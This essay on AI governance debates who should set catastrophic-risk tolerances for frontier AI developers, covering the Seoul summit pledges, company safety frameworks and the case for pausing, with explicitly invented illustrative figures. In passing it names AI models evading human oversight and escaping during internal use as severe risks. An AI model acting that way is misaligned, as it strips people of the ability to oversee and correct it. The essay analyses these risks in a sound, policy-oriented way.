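# The argument that no competent public body yet exists to set AI risk tolerances

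## What a risk tolerance is and who sets it for frontier AI

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. These companies and many governments accept that such models could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Nobody knows how to build the models without any such risk, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. At present each developer decides for itself. One defence of this arrangement is that no public body yet has both the expertise to make the decision and the legal authority to impose it, so developers must make it until one does. Critics reply that developers should slow down instead, that government institutes are already building the expertise, or that the argument serves developers by delaying oversight.

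### Tolerances and thresholds

Risk is usually defined as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A catastrophic risk is the chance of a very large harm, such as thousands of deaths. A risk tolerance is the amount of risk a decision-maker is willing to accept, whether or not it is written down. A risk threshold is a tolerance written down as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, usually in numbers. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation use such limits.

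Frontier developers rely mainly on a different instrument, the capability threshold, which is a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt under a developer's policy. One example is the ability to give an untrained person real help in producing a pathogen. The policy that sets out the thresholds and their safeguards is called a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Capability thresholds are attractive because a company can test what a model can do far more easily than it can calculate the probability that someone will use the model to kill people.

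People use threshold terms differently. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society about 98 statements on thresholds in the autumn of 2024. They defined a capability threshold by both "model capabilities and adequate mitigations", but noted that some people define it by capabilities alone. They used "red line" only for a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

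Governments have set thresholds for training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Such thresholds help officials pick out the models that deserve scrutiny, but they do not set an acceptable level of risk. The survey's respondents widely agreed that nobody should use training compute alone to set that level.

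### What a capability threshold leaves unsaid

An example shows how a tolerance can hide inside a capability threshold. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that the chance of a biological attack in any given year is 0.10%, and that a new model, released without safeguards, would raise it to 0.15%. The developer adds safeguards, such as filters on dangerous answers and checks on who is using the model, and these remove 80% of the increase of 0.05 percentage points. An increase of 0.01 percentage points remains, which is one extra chance in ten thousand each year. If an attack would kill a million people, the expected number of extra deaths is

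0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 a year.

"Expected" here means an average over possible outcomes. In nearly every year the model causes no deaths, and in about one year in ten thousand it leads to a million.

The tolerance question is whether the hundred deaths are acceptable. One person might accept them because the same model would speed up medical research and save more lives than that. Another might refuse because they focus on the million deaths rather than the hundred, or because the people at risk never agreed to bear it. Better data on pathogens might change the figure, but it would not settle the question.

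Now suppose that the developer's safety framework contains the rule "safeguards required above level X". The model is above level X, the safeguards are in place, and the company releases it. The number 100 appears nowhere in the framework, yet the company has accepted it. Had it been content with weaker safeguards, or insisted on stronger ones, it would have accepted a different number under the same rule:

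| Share of the increase that the safeguards remove | Increase that remains (percentage points a year) | Expected extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 500 |
| 60% | 0.02 | 200 |
| 80% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 25 |

Whoever decides that a set of safeguards is adequate is choosing a row of this table, knowingly or not. Where level X is set also matters, because the company releases a model that falls just short of it without extra safeguards. If that weaker model raises the yearly chance of an attack by 0.02 percentage points, the company has accepted 200 expected deaths a year from it and only 100 from the stronger model, which is probably not what anyone intended. When several companies follow similar rules, the total risk can also be higher than any of them chose. If five companies each release a model that leaves an increase of 0.01 percentage points, and the increases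 add up, the public faces 500 expected deaths a year.

The experts in the survey saw part of this problem. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), they gave a mean of 1.13 to the statement that it is unclear which safeguards would be adequate for which level of capability. They were less supportive of deriving capability thresholds from explicit risk thresholds as a remedy (0.54). Respondents from the private sector were close to neutral on it (−0.08), while the others leaned in favour (0.70). The private-sector group was small, about a fifth of those who gave their sector, and not everyone in it worked for an AI developer. Some may simply have doubted that anyone can estimate the risks well enough for this to be worthwhile.

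A tolerance can also have two limits. Safety regulators in several industries set an upper limit, above which a risk is unacceptable, and a lower one, below which no further reduction is required. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a principle called "as low as reasonably practicable". The survey's respondents favoured this arrangement for AI. In the example, the upper limit might be 1,000 expected deaths a year and the lower limit one. The developer, with 100 expected deaths a year, would then have to show why it had not paid for the safeguards in the bottom row of the table.

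### Three tasks

People speak of "setting the tolerance" as if it were one act. In practice the phrase covers three tasks.

The first task is to estimate the risk, which in the example means producing the 0.10%, the 0.15%, the 80% and the million. This takes biologists, security specialists and people who know how to test models, and even they may not do it well, since the survey's respondents agreed (1.23) that reliable methods for estimating these risks are lacking. The second is to judge whether the estimated risk is acceptable, which in the example means saying yes or no to the hundred deaths. The third is to enforce that judgement by making sure that a developer whose model exceeds the tolerance adds safeguards or withholds the model, even if it would rather not.

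The developers' argument relies on expertise and authority, which do not cover these tasks equally well. Expertise is the ability to estimate the risks of an AI system and judge evidence about them, so it applies to the first task. Authority is the legal power to impose a tolerance on developers and enforce it, so it applies to the last. The judgement of acceptability does not fit clearly under either. An agency could have excellent scientists and a strong statute and still have to decide how many expected deaths are too many.

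These tasks can be divided, so a legislature could fix the limit, developers could supply the estimates, and a regulator could check them and punish breaches. Schuett and colleagues asked about one such split, in which governments set the outer bounds and companies set individual thresholds within them, and found no clear opinion (−0.03). Respondents clearly rejected a proposal close to the developers' argument, that companies alone should set thresholds for now and governments should do so later (−1.03).

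The tasks are still hard to keep apart, because estimates of rare events are uncertain and somebody has to decide how to handle that uncertainty. Suppose, in the same invented case, that experts put the remaining increase anywhere between 0.002 and 0.05 percentage points, or between 20 and 500 expected deaths, and that the limit is 150. A developer that reports its middle estimate of 100 is within the limit, while one that reports the cautious estimate of 500 is far over it. This seemingly technical choice determines whether the model goes on sale. The survey's respondents agreed strongly that companies may downplay risks to stay within a threshold (1.44), and even more strongly that conflicts of interest can affect how anyone sets a threshold (1.54, the second-highest score of all 98 statements).

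For now, frontier developers do most of the work on all three tasks. Their staff test the models and estimate the risks, their managers decide what is acceptable, and the companies apply their own frameworks to themselves. AI safety institutes help estimate the risks. These are government bodies that test and research advanced models, usually without regulatory powers. Legislators have begun to impose duties on developers through the AI Act and other laws, but companies still largely choose the acceptable level of risk.

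### The two Seoul texts

The arrangement draws heavily on two documents from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, one signed by companies and the other by government ministers. The summit was the second in a series of international meetings that began at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023.

Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, published on 21 May 2024. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the update notes on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories undertook to state the point at which a severe risk, without adequate safeguards, would be "deemed intolerable". The context makes clear that each company decides this for itself, and the law firm Freshfields said so explicitly in its summary for clients. The UK government added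 in its press release that, in the most extreme circumstances, companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold. Companies would take input on the thresholds from "trusted actors including home governments as appropriate" and publish them before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

The Commitments left all three tasks to companies, which would measure the risks, decide which were intolerable, and restrain themselves. Governments might advise them. Because the Commitments were voluntary, a company that broke them risked little besides its reputation.

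A day later, ministers from 27 countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom but not China, and a representative of the European Union issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that they had a role in "identifying thresholds" for frontier AI, and planned to work with companies, civil society and academia to find the level at which the risk from a model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They said a model could pose severe risks by helping non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons or by evading human oversight. They made the pledge "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit.

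Ministers promised only a plan, with the ambition of producing proposals for others to consider. Companies had undertaken to say which risks were intolerable, but ministers undertook to say which were severe. People can agree that a risk is severe and still disagree about whether to run it, so ministers could have kept their word in full without settling how much risk is acceptable. The phrase "appropriate mitigations" raises the same difficulty as "safeguards required above level X". Ministers did recognise a role in establishing frameworks for managing risks in their own countries, but they set no deadline for it and reaffirmed "the particular responsibility of developers" for safety. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* described the pledge more boldly, as the first agreement by countries to "develop shared risk thresholds", a phrase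 that does not appear in the ministers' statement.

The companies at least had written policies. In August 2025, Schuett and colleagues noted that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contained commitments to pause development and deployment, or something close to that, if a model passed a capability threshold and the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. The companies chose the thresholds themselves.

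Governments made no progress on their half of the Seoul pledges at the Paris summit. CFG's *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, from a European think tank, had urged the Seoul signatories to take first steps there towards international thresholds. The newsletter Transformer's *Leaked* published the text of the Paris statement and observed that it built on none of the commitments from earlier summits, including the threshold pledge. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reported that 61 countries signed the final declaration, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States refused, as did the United Kingdom, which had co-chaired the Seoul summit nine months earlier. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from a British defence and security institute, reported that the organisers also left out of the programme any follow-up from the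 companies that had promised safety frameworks.

The declaration that 87 countries and two international bodies endorsed a year later, at the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi in February 2026, does not mention thresholds. In its passage on safety, the participants recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". Of the 27 countries whose ministers had joined the Seoul statement, all but Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China, which had not joined the Seoul statement. Companies also made new "frontier AI commitments" in New Delhi, which covered sharing data on how people use AI and improving AI in under-represented languages, as Perrigo (2026) reported for *Time* in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*. By late 2026 the summit series had still produced no shared threshold.

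This record provides little evidence about whether governments are competent to set a risk tolerance, because they dropped the work before showing whether they could do it. The most explicit statement of motive at New Delhi was political. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy research institute, pointed out to Perrigo that frontier development takes place almost entirely in the United States, with a little in China, so other governments have few ways to force action. A single national government with jurisdiction over the developers would not face that obstacle.

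## The developers' argument for deciding in the meantime

After governments let their half of the Seoul pledges lapse, developers kept setting their own risk tolerances. The argument for this arrangement has five steps.

1. Anyone who builds or releases a frontier model accepts some risk on the public's behalf, so somebody sets a tolerance whether or not they write it down.
2. Ideally a public body would set it.
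3. No public body yet has both the expertise and the authority to do so.
4. Companies will build frontier models in the meantime, and developers know those models best.
5. Developers should therefore set the tolerance, provisionally, until a competent public body can take over.

Critics dispute different steps of the argument. People who want developers to slow down reject the forecast in step 4, because a company that waits does not need an interim tolerance for its next model. People who point to the AI safety institutes dispute step 3, or at least the part about expertise. People who think the argument delays oversight reply that developers help keep step 3 true, in which case the word "provisionally" in step 5 means very little.

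Most researchers who support the early steps do not endorse the last one. Anthropic, which has written about the question at length, acts on step 5 while saying that somebody else should eventually judge its models.

### Why a public body should choose

The first step of the developers' argument is hard to dispute. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) pointed out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies "necessarily accept some level of risk" when they decide whether to train or release a model. In the first version of its safety framework, Anthropic (2023) distinguished the risks of using a model from the risks of possessing one, because a thief could steal it or it could escape during internal use. A developer therefore accepts some risk before it has any customers, and a public body that examined only releases would review the model after that risk had been taken.

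On step 2, Koessler and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, called regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". Part of the explanation is that whoever sets a threshold has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, what to do about uncertainty in both, and how much the cost of safeguards should count.

Regulators in other industries have made such choices. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's annual risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. Engineers can calculate the risk at a school, but their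 calculations can't establish that children should face less risk than other people.

Koessler and colleagues, however, encouraged developers to start experimenting at once rather than wait for a regulator. Developers would write down risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Koessler and colleagues argued that a written limit makes it harder for a company to rationalise whatever level of risk it is already running. Because they shared the surveyed experts' doubts about risk estimates, they did not want any threshold to settle a decision by itself. Their proposal gives developers a more modest interim role than step 5 does. Developers would practise with thresholds while regulators also explore the subject and society discusses how much risk it will accept.

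Anthropic agrees with step 2, up to a point. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force from July of that year, says that the best arrangement is probably for "third parties" to govern all the relevant developers. They would decide which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems, and which arguments are good enough. Anthropic's reason counts against its own present role. The policy asks for strong arguments instead of fixed lists of safeguards, and "one actor's view of what constitutes good risk assessment" may differ greatly from another's. The third parties need not be public bodies, though. Anthropic mentioned national regulation as one form, and suggested that in the shorter run auditors and standard-setting organisations might enforce standards through voluntary arrangements.

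The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since gone further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November. He wrote that the risks depend on the people who build AI and on "the societies that govern it", and he proposed principles for legislation. Mathur reported in the Indian newspaper Business Standard (*Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*) that under the plan government agencies or licensed private organisations would test new models. Regulators could then block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk was unacceptable. The Argentine newspaper La Nación, in *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, also listed a power to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

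A regulator that can block any unacceptable risk decides what is unacceptable, so giving it that power would take the judgement away from the company. If the regulator instead compares safeguards with a capability threshold, it sets the tolerance only if it also chooses the threshold and decides what counts as matching. Critics doubt that Anthropic wants to give up so much. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relayed the complaint that a draft bill the company shared with Congress would make it very hard for the executive branch to block a model.

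The developer that has argued most openly about its own role does not claim a permanent right to set risk tolerances. Its case for setting them now depends on the gap described in step 3.

### What is missing from public bodies

People explain that gap in several ways. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, a chapter on how to regulate frontier AI, assumed that regulators have "limited expertise and access to information". Lack of expertise and lack of access are separate problems. A regulator may know too little about a model because the company holds the test results and no law requires it to share them. A legislature could fix that with one statute, but hiring and training people who can interpret the results would take longer.

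Anthropic's explanation is mostly about evidence and politics. When it rewrote its framework in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) recalled what it had expected capability thresholds to do. If a model crossed one, the company would add safeguards and take its evidence to governments and other companies, which it hoped would then act as well. In practice, it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models came to pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Meanwhile, American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal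 level".

Neither problem shows that officials are less competent than developers. The evidence puzzled Anthropic too, and the political climate affects governments' willingness to act rather than their competence. Anthropic described effective government engagement as "both necessary and achievable". It also quoted a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that the highest standard of protection against model theft would probably need help from the national security community. The state has expertise in this area that developers lack.

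Whether a government is unable or unwilling to set AI risk tolerances affects how it might come to set them, though the difference may not seem to matter to the public, since either way nobody with authority is choosing. An agency that lacks expertise can hire experts, but an unwilling government will act only when enough people press for a law. Developers are among those who can press for or against one.

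Amodei has also blamed speed. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. In only four years, he wrote, AI models had gone from struggling with a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If governments are that slow and AI is that fast, an agency might learn to judge last year's models and still be unprepared for this year's. (In Tolkien's story the trees do march in the end, and they win.)

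Time would not solve the problem that Dean Ball described in 2026 in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, doubted that the United States could license AI the way the Food and Drug Administration licenses medicines. The risks of a general-purpose technology are so varied, he wrote, that it is hard to imagine how a single body "could get its hands around them all". He also expected the industry and its opponents to put political pressure on such a body, and thought licensing would concentrate too much power over so basic a technology.

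Ball did not claim that no public body could ever be competent, but his point gives that claim some support. If the obstacle is the breadth of the risks, the competent body in step 5 may never exist, and the provisional arrangement would become permanent. His objection is strongest against a single licensing body for everything and weaker against several agencies that each handle a risk close to what they already know, with health officials judging pathogens, for instance, and security officials judging cyberattacks. Political pressure is also a weak reason to prefer developers, who are under pressure from investors and customers.

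Ball did not prefer them. He thought a laissez-faire approach was unlikely to work either, and proposed transparency rules for the most serious risks, funding for federal testing, and a network of private organisations, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), to check developers' claims about their safeguards. These measures would improve estimates of risk, but they leave open who decides how much risk is acceptable.

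### Why developers might fill the gap

Step 4 combines a forecast with a claim about knowledge. Anthropic made the forecast in the introduction to its current policy, warning that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued with weak ones, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Amodei has called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The people making these forecasts help determine whether they come true, so a developer's prediction that developers will carry on is partly a statement of intent.

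A good example supports the claim about knowledge. In 2026 Anthropic trained a model called Mythos and announced that it was too good at hacking to be made generally available. The company gave access to firms such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase so that they could repair weaknesses the model had found in important software. In Ball's account, the chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury Secretary called an urgent meeting of bank leaders only afterwards. No outside body was able to make the initial decision to restrict the model, and if Anthropic had waited for one to form a view, nobody would have begun the repairs. But Anthropic had also decided to train the model, and it chose who would get early access.

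Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave a more general reason for companies to act before the science is ready. Regulators of nuclear power can calculate the chances of a limited set of accidents, and regulators of medicines can rely on trials, but for AI-assisted weapons there were no past incidents to count and no models to study that clearly posed the danger. The unknowns he listed included which weapons AI could help with, which groups it could help, how much, and whether safeguards would stop them. He argued that reliable answers might not exist until the dangerous systems existed, and that a mature practice of risk management could take decades.

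Karnofsky was unconvinced both by people who wanted to delay AI until risk management matured and by people who wanted to delay regulation and let AI proceed without restrictions. He suggested that companies develop their safety frameworks as they develop their products, by publishing a rough version, finding its flaws and improving it. He admitted that the commitments in these frameworks were often vague and thinly justified, but thought critics would do better to ask how often companies revised them and whether they resolved the questions they had left open. He thought policymakers could encourage this work without setting its details too early.

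Anthropic has done well at revising its policy frequently. It published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven other companies that have adopted similar frameworks, and describes the frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Companies' interim work can evidently help legislators, who might otherwise have had to start from nothing.

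The comparison with products does not hold for the tolerance itself. When a product has a fault, customers complain and the company repairs it. Some parts of risk management work similarly. For example, if a filter lets dangerous answers through, testers can find out within days. But suppose a company has accepted an extra one in a hundred chance of a catastrophe each year, when the public would have accepted only one in ten thousand. The chance of no catastrophe in the first five years is still 0.99⁵, or about 95%. Five years without a catastrophe are likely under either tolerance, so the company would learn almost nothing from them about whether its choice was too loose. Karnofsky's method can improve the tests and the safeguards, but it can do very little to correct a bad judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

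The 2024 chapter by Schuett and colleagues, a different work from the later survey of experts, starts from much the same facts and arrives at another arrangement. Its assumptions include several that a developer would welcome:

- the risks change quickly and nobody understands them well
- many safety practices are new
- developers are best placed to invent better ones
- regulators have limited expertise and information.

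But Schuett and colleagues also assumed that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. Finally, they assumed that developers can cope with some uncertainty about what the law requires.

Schuett and colleagues concluded that legislators should begin with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, and ensure that regulators and outside parties closely monitor how companies apply them. They also argued that governments should urgently build regulatory capacity and that the rules should probably become more specific over time. They conceded that principles give companies less certainty than detailed rules and cost more to enforce. They added that anyone who rejected their assumptions might have reason to prefer more detailed rules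 from the start.

This sequence exposes a weakness in the developers' argument, which assumes that a public body needs both expertise and authority before it can begin. In the chapter's plan, the body gets authority first and develops expertise as it works. A company proposes what "safe" should mean for its model, and a regulator who could not have written the proposal may still be able to see that it is inadequate. Step 3 could therefore be true today without being a reason to delay a law. The plan does need regulators who can recognise a poor safety argument. That takes less skill than writing a good one, but it may still be a lot to ask of a new agency.

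### Knowing most and having the right

Even if the first four steps are all true, step 5 still moves from the question of who knows most to that of who may decide.

Imagine a company owns a dam above a town, in a country with no dam inspectors. Its engineers know the dam better than anyone. The company promises never to let the water rise above 80 metres, the level at which the engineers estimate a one in 10,000 chance per year that the dam bursts. This rule protects the town better than no rule would, and the townspeople can reproach the company if it breaks its word. But a resident may ask why the figure is one in 10,000 and not one in a million, or why the company got to pick it. Knowing the dam well doesn't settle either question, and the company has a financial interest in the choice because it sells the dam's electricity.

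The company is free to adopt the rule, as anyone is free to limit their own conduct. But filling the dam to 80 metres puts other people in danger, and promising not to put them in greater danger does not give the company their permission. Similarly, every restraint that a safety framework places on the developer may be welcome, but the developer may still have no right to impose the risk that remains.

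Developers can fairly reply that nobody can ask permission from everyone a new technology might endanger, and that every driver puts strangers at risk without asking them. But drivers obey speed limits that public authorities set, they face the same danger from other drivers, and no single driver can kill a million people.

Anthropic's better reply is that if five companies own dams above the same town and the most careful one drains its reservoir, the town still lives below the other four. It has also lost the owner most likely to show the rest how to build a safer dam. That may be enough to show that the careful company does nothing wrong by carrying on. But every owner who can point to a worse one may reason the same way, and if they all do, none of them will drain their reservoirs.

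This reasoning has already changed Anthropic's limits. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic measured the danger of its models against a world without other advanced AI systems. It explained in a footnote that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic may justify going ahead partly through a "marginal risk analysis", which is an argument that its systems add relatively little to the risks that others unavoidably pose. It must then explain how its safeguards compare with those of competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help oversee the company, must both approve. The rewrite that introduced this approach also dropped the earlier pledge to pause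 regardless of what competitors did.

There may be good reasons for the change, but it altered the company's basis for deciding what risk is acceptable, and the people who bear that risk had no say. The company can move the limits it sets for itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, can propose amendments, which the board approves after consulting the Trust.

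Business ethicists have studied this problem in other industries. In work published from the 2000s onwards, Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo discussed multinational companies that take on tasks governments neglect, such as setting labour standards in countries that do not enforce any. In their view, a company that does a government's work becomes a political actor and must earn political legitimacy by justifying itself in open discussion with the people its decisions affect. On this account, a developer's superior knowledge is useful in that discussion but does not entitle the developer to choose the public's risk tolerance.

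In 1970 the economist Milton Friedman argued that a manager who pursues public purposes with shareholders' money acts as an unelected civil servant, and that such purposes belong to government. Following his advice would not solve the problem for an AI developer, because a company that does not consider the public's risk tolerance still exposes the public to risk. But his description of an unelected civil servant fits a chief executive who decides how much catastrophic risk everyone else should accept.

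A frontier developer is also in a more awkward position than a company that polices its suppliers' factories, which mostly restrains other people and usually does so at some expense to itself. The developer is limiting a danger that it creates, and a looser limit lets it sell more and sell sooner. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises this problem in response to Amodei's call in September to slow the frontier. Karpf, a frequent critic of technology executives' manifestos, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, with talk of a $30 trillion market. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Two months later, Amodei proposed a regulator with the power to block models, which partly answers Karpf's objection, but developers will still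 set the limits until a legislature adopts the proposal.

### What an interim power needs

If a company is going to build a model, it should set a risk limit rather than have none. The objection is to treating that limit as settled because the company set it. The company's temporary power to set the limit is justified by the absence of the proper decision-maker, so it should reach no further than that absence requires. That implies four conditions: necessity, openness, outside review and a stated end. Anthropic's current policy meets some of these conditions better than others.

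A decision is necessary if it cannot wait and nobody better placed can make it. If a developer could postpone a release for three months without the public losing much, while an AI safety institute examined the model, it would not need to decide alone. Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that explains whether, and why, the benefits of its models justify the risks. Where it relies on the argument about marginal risk, it must also describe what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models in use or advancing the frontier. But the reports are not required to compare releasing a model now with releasing it later, a comparison that would show whether the company had to decide when it did.

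Openness means outsiders can see the tolerance and dispute it. Anthropic does fairly well on process. It promises to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version of a report and to show the full text to at least 200 employees. It also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk from all developers. The tolerance is harder to find. For biological and chemical weapons of known kinds, the policy recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, but it gives no figure for "significantly". In the invented example of a model that raises the chance of a biological attack, a reader could not tell whether the company would accept 25 expected deaths a year or 500.

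Outside review should let someone with no stake in the answer contradict the developer. Anthropic requires reviewers of its Risk Reports to have experience in testing for dangerous capabilities, reasons to be candid and no financial interest in the company. They see an almost complete text, and the company asks them to publish their disagreements within 30 days. But a full review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research, as the policy defines it, and the public version omits information that matters to the overall risk. The Trust may also ask for one. In February 2026 Anthropic said that its models at the time did not yet require external review, though it was running trials of the process. Each year a third party also checks whether the company followed its procedures, but "not substantive outcomes".

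Even a full review does not bind the company. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do with the model. A reviewer who thinks the risk is too high can say so in public, and may embarrass the company into changing course, but cannot stop it. Anthropic also chooses the reviewers, subject to the Trust's approval. The company acknowledges that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for such reviews, and calls the practice an experiment.

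The policy is weakest on when Anthropic would stop making the decision itself. Anthropic expects that third parties should ultimately judge developers' safety arguments, but it names no date, test or event that would trigger the handover. The first version offered even less. Its procedural commitments mentioned governments in only one scenario, in which a reckless actor such as a rogue state was close to causing a global catastrophe with AI. Anthropic said it might then loosen its own restrictions to help the defence, but only "in consultation with governmental authorities". Those procedural commitments gave public bodies no role in setting the limits in ordinary times. The advisory role that the Seoul Commitments gave to home governments also falls some way short of a handover.

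Such a condition would not be especially hard to write, because the current policy already contains promises that depend on what others do. For example, if Anthropic has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and will delay its own models until it can. A handover clause could take the same form. The company might promise not to release a model over a public agency's objection, whether or not the law requires it to obey, once the agency can obtain the model and the unredacted Risk Report, can run its own tests, and has published the limit it applies.

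Such a promise would supply some of the authority that is missing according to step 3. A developer can agree to follow an AI safety institute's judgement without a statute. The promise would be weaker than a law, because the board could withdraw it, and competitors that had made no such promise might gain from the delay. Those are reasons to prefer legislation, or to make the promise depend on similar promises from rivals. The clause could also cover risks one at a time, which would address Ball's worry about breadth. A company might accept an agency's judgement on biological weapons as soon as the agency could test for them, and keep the decision about automated AI research until somebody outside the industry could judge that too.

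## The reply that developers should slow down instead

People who reply that frontier developers should slow down accept the developers' premise that no competent public body exists to set risk tolerances, but conclude that developers should wait rather than set the tolerances themselves. They argue that if nobody entitled to accept a catastrophic risk on the public's behalf can yet do so, then nobody has accepted it, and a company that goes ahead imposes it on people who never agreed. Similarly, if a hospital has no ethics committee, a researcher who wants to test a new drug on patients has to wait. She cannot approve the trial herself on the ground that she knows the drug best.

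In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter, reproduced on the Longterm Wiki, that called on every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, for at least six months. The signatories asked whether people should build minds that might replace them, and wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". In October 2025 the institute published a second text, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google in 2023 to speak freely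 about the dangers of AI, was one of the signatories. Scientific consensus would settle how large the risk is, and public buy-in would settle whether it is acceptable, so the companies would decide neither.

A strict version of the default would forbid driving. Campaigners therefore have to say where the default begins to apply, and the line they draw is also a tolerance. In 2023 they drew it at GPT-4. That now looks low, since companies have released many stronger models without a catastrophe, although a few years without one is weak evidence. Still, campaigners who draw the line too low don't directly endanger anyone, unlike developers who draw it too high.

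Waiting also harms people. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalled that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Patients who die during a delay will not have agreed to it. Campaigners can answer that a pause postpones cures, while a large enough catastrophe is permanent. That answer is good for a pause of a year or two but weaker for an open-ended one. A commenter on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the United States would need four to six years to produce an enforceable rule, because Congress has to fund and staff an agency before the agency can start drafting. This is one reader's guess, but if it is roughly right, waiting for a competent regulator would take years.

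### What a lone pause does to the total risk

Developers mostly answer that if one of them pauses alone, less careful rivals will take the lead. A small model with invented numbers shows when such a pause would leave the public in more danger.

Suppose that a careful developer has a chance *c* of building a dangerous system before anyone else, and that its system would carry a risk *s* of catastrophe. If a rival builds the system first, the risk is *r*. When the developer carries on, the total risk is

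*cs* + (1 − *c*)*r*.

When it pauses for good, a rival is certain to be first. But the pause may also remove a share *d* of the rivals' risk, for instance because other companies follow or because the alarm helps to pass a law. The total is then (1 − *d*)*r*. Pausing lowers the total risk only if

*d* > *c*(1 − *s*/*r*).

With *c* = 0.3, *s* = 5% and *r* = 10%, the risk from carrying on is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 10% = 8.5%. If the developer pauses and rivals do not respond, the risk is 10%. Pausing is therefore safer only if it cuts the rivals' risk by more than 15%, from 10% to below 8.5%.

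| Chance of being first (*c*) | Developer's risk (*s*) | Rivals' risk (*r*) | Total risk if the developer carries on | Share of rivals' risk a pause must remove (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | 10% | 8.5% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 1% | 10% | 7.3% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 10% | 9.7% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 10% | 7.0% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 10% | 9.5% | 5% |

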